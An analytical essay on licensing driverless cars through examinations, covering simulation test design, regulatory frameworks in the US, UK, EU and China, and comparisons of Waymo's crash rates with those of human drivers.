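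The Michigan assessment detects bad judgement only when it causes a collision. Only one of its 14 scenarios, a traffic light, tests compliance with traffic law, and Liu and colleagues want to add more. Their crash rate also excludes laps in which the car got stuck, so a very timid car could score well. Fisher and colleagues warn of the same problem in air traffic control, where a system could prevent every conflict by grounding all the aircraft. They propose specifying how much traffic the system must handle. A driving examiner could likewise require the car to finish its route in a reasonable time.

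### A helicopter that lands by itself

Aviation offers a test of judgement on a real machine. In *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (2020), the naval officer Donald Costello studied the task of choosing a landing zone and landing a helicopter there. The Navy reserves this decision for qualified pilots, who first complete a syllabus and go before an oral board.

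Costello broke the pilot's procedure down into basic requirements and turned them into a specification that a computer could check for consistency. One requirement rules out a landing zone if its elevation or the wind is outside the limits. He then analysed flight tests of an autonomous system that landed in fields and at a simulated military base. The system could do the task under controlled conditions, but not in conditions that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would use judgement.

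The result fits Cummings's framework closely because the system handled the part of the task that Costello could write down as rules. The result comes from one system on one task, and later systems may do better, but this one would have passed an examination limited to the planned conditions.

Costello also used simulation to work out how far an aircraft's sensors can degrade before it perceives its surroundings too poorly to make sound decisions. That limit gives an examiner something measurable to test. A machine doesn't have to solve every problem if it can detect when it has too little information to continue.

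### What age and experience add to a human licence

Philip Koopman's objection that a licence also requires "being 16" applies most strongly to this part of the examination. Koopman and Wagner (2020) extend this objection in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, arguing that the age limit, supervised instruction and a short observation by an official serve as proxies for common sense, which the road test does not stress. Society accepts these proxies because it has long experience of how people develop and because insurance is compulsory. They see no equivalent way to establish a machine's maturity by testing alone.

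Fisher and colleagues show that pilot licensing relies on knowledge and traits that no examiner checks. Pilots know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, can recognise a sound as bad without having heard it before, would notice if a wing came off, and do not want to die. In one incident, an exploding engine set off many apparently unrelated alerts, and the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. Software might have treated each alert as a separate fault. Some checks become unnecessary for a machine, however, because it has no ego and so would not resent criticism of its flying.

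An examiner can list these assumptions and turn each one into a scenario. But there is no clear point at which the list is complete, because people rarely notice what they take for granted until they encounter something that lacks it.

Koopman and Wagner also explain why more test driving isn't enough. There can be so many rare hazards that they matter together, even though each hardly ever occurs. If, for example, there are 1,000 different hazards and a car meets each one on average once in 100 million miles, about 37% of them will not have come up after 100 million miles of testing. The car will then meet one of those 370 or so unfamiliar hazards about every 270,000 miles.

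### Can a better examination make up for it?

One reply is to test more situations. Liu and his colleague Greg McGuire write in The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test* that their group now has roughly 50 tests and hundreds of scenarios. They have put several commercial systems through the licensing test and found faults that the developers needed to correct. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which more than 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that holds generally, a test of ordinary competence would catch more faults than Koopman's emphasis on the unexpected implies. It would still miss rare hazards, and Liu accepts that no test can prevent every crash (Krisher, 2024, *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*).

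Hidden cases address a different weakness, the temptation to train for the test. In the Michigan simulation the other drivers behave differently on every lap, so a developer cannot tune the system to a known sequence of events. This is better than a fixed route, as the roundabout bug shows. The simulator can still only produce the kinds of events that somebody has programmed. It can endlessly vary a bad lane change, but it will not include a police officer waving traffic through a red light unless somebody adds one.

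Supervised experience comes closest to answering Koopman's objection, because a record of how the machine behaves takes the place of the years a teenager spends growing up. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) points out that drivers, pilots and ship's officers earn their licences in stages, with an approval at each one. Koopman and Wagner favour small pilot deployments after as much testing as is practicable, if the developer also shows sound engineering and a strong safety culture. The developer would have to investigate near misses and fix their causes without waiting for crashes. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so evidence from them accumulates faster.

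This amounts to graduated licensing with an emphasis on monitoring, in which the examination is one of several stages. Like letting learners drive on public roads, it exposes the public to some risk, because the machine's judgement is still uncertain. But a software flaw affects every car in the fleet, whereas a learner's blind spot affects only one, which is a good reason to keep early deployments small.

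The 2026 argument in Science Robotics that familiar exams may build trust addresses a different problem, public distrust. Liu and McGuire quote a survey in which only 13% of American drivers would trust a self-driving car to carry them. But a familiar exam could also mislead people. When a person passes a driving test, everyone rightly assumes that the new driver has a good deal of common sense that the examiner never checked. If Pfotenhauer and colleagues are right about trust, people may assume the same of a machine that passes, and Koopman argues that this assumption might be false. The certificate would need to state plainly which conditions the examiner had tested.

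### A closed freeway

A hypothetical case shows what such an examination would have to include. Suppose several driverless cars enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tries to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. No car hits anything, and nobody is hurt.

As with the inflatable pedestrian, the examination needs to measure more than collisions. A car should fail for entering a closed road, even if it comes out undamaged. Roadworks are an obvious scenario to include, and Bauchwitz and Cummings had already built a mock version for their Tesla tests. The examiner could vary the cones, signs, lighting and lane layout, and keep some arrangements secret.

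The patrol cars are a harder test of judgement. Going around a stopped vehicle is often right, since a car that never did so would get stuck behind every parked van. But the patrol cars are blocking the road on purpose, so the car should stay behind them. It has to recognise that a usual manoeuvre is forbidden, whereas with the cyclist it has to depart from its usual rule. An examiner would have to pair the two kinds of case, with a broken-down car in one run and a police roadblock in the next, so that a car could not pass by always being bold or always being cautious.

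The examination should also give a car credit for detecting a situation it cannot interpret and requesting help, provided it does so safely. Stopping suddenly may be acceptable on a quiet street, but in a freeway lane it creates a hazard. The examiner would therefore have to test the response at freeway speed, with traffic behind the car.

These scenarios are all easy to write once somebody has described the incident. An examiner could reasonably anticipate the construction closure, and perhaps the patrol cars too, but a real incident may involve something no examiner has thought of. The cars could have the freeway problem despite a good overall crash record, and it would not be evidence that they drive badly in town. An examiner would therefore have to grade freeways and city streets separately, and could give a car that fails only on freeways a licence restricted to city streets.

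## Who would give the examination and how it fits current regulation

A licence restricted to city streets needs an authority that can issue it, enforce its limits and revoke it. In the United States, Cummings would have NHTSA lead. The agency would bring together carmakers, their main suppliers, programmers and academics who follow machine learning and computer vision to agree on the tests. She told Martin that NHTSA could "quarterback the situation" while companies and outside experts solved some of the problems themselves. According to Duke Today, she called this group a national consortium in her April 2018 briefing to congressional staff and wanted it to enforce transparency as well.

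Cummings wanted the companies involved partly because, in her view, NHTSA had nobody on its staff who would understand how to set up such tests. Carmakers know the most about how their systems fail, but they would be helping to design tests for their own cars, and each has a reason to favor what its cars do well. NHTSA could limit the problem by letting the consortium decide which abilities to measure, but setting the pass mark and choosing the scenes itself.

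By early 2025 Cummings had a more specific plan, which she outlined in *Missy Cummings*, an episode of the Center for Auto Safety's podcast. She proposed a minimum perception test in which a car's software would first have to label enough still images correctly, then take a test with moving objects. She described this as a form of type approval, the European practice in which an authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone can sell it, and said the idea had met resistance at many levels. NHTSA would make the rules for testing software, though a third party might run some of the tests.

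The states would still police the cars on the road. Cummings suggested that they put cameras at intersections where driverless cars repeatedly come close to hitting pedestrians, and fine the company $5,000 for each near miss. A rich company could treat such fines as a running cost, so suspending the licence would be a stronger penalty, as it is for people.

### The pass mark

Cummings would be satisfied with a reliable 10% improvement on human drivers, but proving it would take an enormous amount of driving. Suppose human drivers would have *N* injury crashes over some distance. A car that is 10% better would average 0.9*N*, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about √(0.9*N*). The usual standard for 95% confidence requires the gap of 0.1*N* to be 1.96 times as large as this variation, so *N* has to be about 346.

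*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) puts the rate for human drivers in four American cities at 1.49 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car 10% better than human drivers would have to cover about 230 million miles for a roughly 50% chance of showing that it is better. For a car 80% better, about 5 million miles could be enough. An examiner therefore can't confirm a 10% margin from road mileage before deployment and would have to estimate it from concentrated tests like Michigan's.

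It also matters which human drivers the car is compared with. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car with a lower crash rate is not necessarily "safe". Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard that a car 10% better than the average could still fail to meet.

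Cummings would start with strict tests and relax them as the technology improves. But if a regulator relaxed them for the whole industry, a newcomer would get an easier exam because of other companies' work. Relaxing them only for systems whose own performance justifies it would be safer, and is also how graduated licensing treats people.

In 2025 Cummings gave a reason for adding tests as well. She said on the podcast that nobody can define "safe enough" yet because new kinds of failure keep appearing. Her example was that remote operators, who help the cars from a distance, may have no way to stop a car that is in trouble. IDA, the defence research institute behind the 2016 licensing framework, suggests that in some cases only particular combinations of people and machines that work dependably together should be certified. An examiner could apply this to driverless taxis by including the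 remote operators in the test, for instance by cutting their connection or sending them help requests from several cars at once.

### When the software changes

Cummings left open whether a car should be examined again for each new model or each software upgrade. A full examination after every update would give the most assurance but would delay repairs, and companies might save up fixes to avoid repeated examinations. Periodic examinations, like pilots' check rides, would let a bad update stay in use until the next examination. Examining only major changes requires someone to decide what is major, and a small change in the training data can alter the car's behaviour in situations the developer never checked.

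A workable compromise would be to rerun the recorded and simulated parts of the examination for every release, since computers can do this quickly, and to repeat the track tests when the sensors or the permitted driving conditions change. The examiner could also pick some routine updates at random for a full test.

UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates to vehicles, already provides a partial model. The carmaker has to assess whether an update affects anything the authorities approved and, if so, get the approval extended. This keeps the number of new examinations manageable but leaves the first decision to the company. Cummings complained in 2025 that companies answer criticism by saying a new update has fixed the problem and then ask for another chance. An automatic retest would let the authorities check that claim.

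### Regulators that enter early

Cummings compares NHTSA unfavourably with the regulators of aircraft and drugs. In Duke Today's *The 'Car Wrecks' Ahead in the World of Artificial Intelligence and Transportation*, she says that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works with manufacturers from the earliest point of design, while NHTSA gets involved well after a company has developed, tested and deployed its product. She told congressional staff that the Food and Drug Administration also gets involved earlier than NHTSA does. She also objects to fast-track approval of new products based on their "equivalence" to older ones, because she thinks autonomous vehicles have no equivalent.

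Early involvement would help an examiner. A regulator could require the car to keep the record of detected objects that a vision test needs, before the developer settles on a design that cannot produce one. The regulator might also question a deliberate delay before braking, like Uber's.

The FAA's early involvement did not prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, and its staff did not fully understand the flight-control software behind the crashes. A regulator that gets involved early but has too few experts can end up relying on the company it is supposed to check. Cummings worked at NHTSA after making her proposal, and in 2025 she said that the agency still lacked the right skills. She also faulted it for going about 15 years without researching how to test self-driving cars.

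Drug regulation is a less exact model. A developer of autonomous shuttles, writing for the World Economic Forum (2018), proposed a driving test based on clinical trials for new medicines. Staged trials would limit how many people an unproven system could hurt. But a carmaker can change its software soon after approval, while an approved drug keeps the same composition.

### The law in late 2026

American carmakers still certify their own vehicles. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary national programme for automated vehicles, stating in the proposal that existing methods could not conclusively determine whether a driving system is safe. Cummings agreed that the agency's methods were inadequate but believed better ones were possible. The programme would also not cover companies that chose not to join.

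NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Cummings expected the Trump administration to scrap this requirement, but the agency kept it and raised the amount of damage that triggers a report, starting in June 2025.

The main bill on driverless cars is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in February. It would set national safety standards, override state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A subcommittee advanced the bill 12 to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her co-sponsorship and voted no, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. Congress Docket (2026) listed no further action as of June.

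The bill would require a manufacturer to prepare a safety case for each version of its driving system before selling it, according to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. The safety case would cover the hardware and software, the conditions the system is meant for, the hazards, and the abilities the system needs. This partly answers Cummings's question about updates, and it resembles the dependability case that Tate and colleagues wanted. But the manufacturer would write it, so it would not replace an independent driving test.

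A separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers driverless trucks as part of a $580 billion transport package. It would create the first federal framework for autonomous commercial vehicles that cross state lines, and a House committee passed it 62 to 2 in May, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In mid-November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to drop the bill, Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*.

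In California, companies need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test and deploy autonomous vehicles, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The companies themselves run the tests that support their applications. Cummings, who disclosed that she sometimes does paid work for the state, said nobody knows what California means by "safe enough". Since July 2026, state law has let the police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

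Other countries rely more on outside approval. Henry Liu, who leads the Michigan group, said in Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles* that Europe and China already put autonomous vehicles through basic third-party tests.

| Rules | Outside test of the driving before deployment | Separate test of perception |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | none; manufacturers certify themselves | none |
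| California | none; permits rest on the company's own tests | none |
| Britain (2024 Act) | government must authorise the vehicle; regulations set the methods | not specified in the Act |
| European Union (Regulation 2022/1426) | yes, by an approval authority or its technical service | mainly through driving tests |
| UN Regulation 157 | yes, by a technical service | yes, for detection distance |
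| China (pilot scheme) | yes, under government supervision | mainly through driving tests |

UN Regulation 157 comes closest to Cummings's vision test. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and European countries and Japan apply it. The carmaker declares how far ahead its sensors can detect other road users, and a technical service checks this on a track with targets that include a pedestrian and a motorcycle. The check covers only detection, not recognition. For a system limited to 60 km/h, the detection distance must be at least 46 metres. The stopping-distance calculation used above for the vision test gives about 28 metres at that speed, so the rule leaves some margin.

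Britain's law is also the closest to a driver's licence in that the government can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, and a named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government planned to bring the full scheme into operation in 2027. Cummings was unimpressed by the plans and said in 2025 that self-driving cars made sense at low speeds in limited areas, with good remote support, but were nowhere near ready for highways.

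### Waymo's record

Critics argue that requiring examinations before deployment could delay a technology that saves lives, and that experience on the road is better evidence. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said that people should judge self-driving cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by one viral video, according to Smart Cities Dive.

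Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the longest record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles in the same places, which would make its rate 82% lower. If that is right, and robotaxi trips replace trips by human drivers, every 100 million robotaxi miles prevented by delay would mean about 310 more injury crashes.

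Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police reports and state mileage figures from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the human rate because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that increase, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo would still have an advantage, of about 74%. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because it lacks suitable mileage data for human drivers.

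Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently reached a similar result. They read reports of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised test cars from 2021 to 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police about only 22% of them, even counting doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Nearly half of the 64 cars were empty, which accounts for some of the difference in injuries.

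For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and concentrates on the districts where its cars drive, whereas Teoh and colleagues use a wider urban area that includes Oakland. The size of Waymo's advantage therefore depends heavily on which human rate is used, but both studies find a large advantage, well above the 10% that Cummings asked for.

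### Cummings's own crash figures

Cummings analysed crash rates in *Identifying Research Gaps Through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis* (2024), combining NHTSA's crash reports and its database of fatal crashes with records from two California agencies and federal mileage figures. The podcast's host summarised one result by saying that Waymo's cars and human Uber and Lyft drivers both crash at six times the rate of ordinary drivers, and Cummings did not dispute it. She said the ride-hailing drivers crash largely because they have to use their phones at work. On those figures, replacing an Uber driver with a Waymo would not obviously make a trip more dangerous.

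The gap between six times as many crashes and 68% fewer is probably due largely to differences in what counts as a crash. During the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, companies had to report even trivial contact, while many human drivers never report a dent. Waymo also warns against comparing crashed driverless cars per mile with human crashes per mile. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, so this comparison can make driverless cars look up to twice as bad. These general warnings were not replies to Cummings's paper, but any study that combines such sources has to address them.

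Her study also found that the most common crash was another vehicle hitting the driverless car from behind. The podcast's hosts took this as a sign that the cars brake for things that aren't there. Cummings agreed, and said NHTSA's crash reports contain evidence of this phantom braking. But rear-end crashes can also make up a large share because other kinds have become rare. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers' cars, although with only 13 cases they could not rule out equal rates.

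Cummings said in an early 2025 interview that Waymo would need at least 250 million miles for a fair comparison with human drivers, a threshold it has since passed. Her figure is about right for deaths. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/*n* rule a company would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that it does better. Injuries are much more common, so comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles. In the same interview, she said it was undeniable that Waymo's cars were not safer than human drivers, which is hard to reconcile with her view that a definitive comparison was still years away.

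### Why a good record does not replace an examination

Companies can build such a record only by first exposing the public to the risk. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both companies later closed their programmes.

Teoh and colleagues also caution that their results for Waymo may not apply to other companies or to new locations. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires them to. Even Waymo's total mileage covers many software versions, and the newest may have driven only a small part of it.

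According to its safety page, Waymo approves each new release before deployment using its own tests and safety case. It uses crash figures afterward to check that this process works, not to decide whether a new version is ready. Waymo therefore already examines its cars before deployment, but it also sets the passing standard and judges whether the cars meet it.

An outside examination doesn't have to delay a good system for long. Liu argues that companies confident enough to deploy widely should find a test of basic competence easy. A regulator could also credit a good record by requiring only the simulated tests for Waymo's routine updates. It could keep the full examination for newcomers and for conditions the record doesn't cover, such as snow, which is rare in all the cities in Waymo's comparison.
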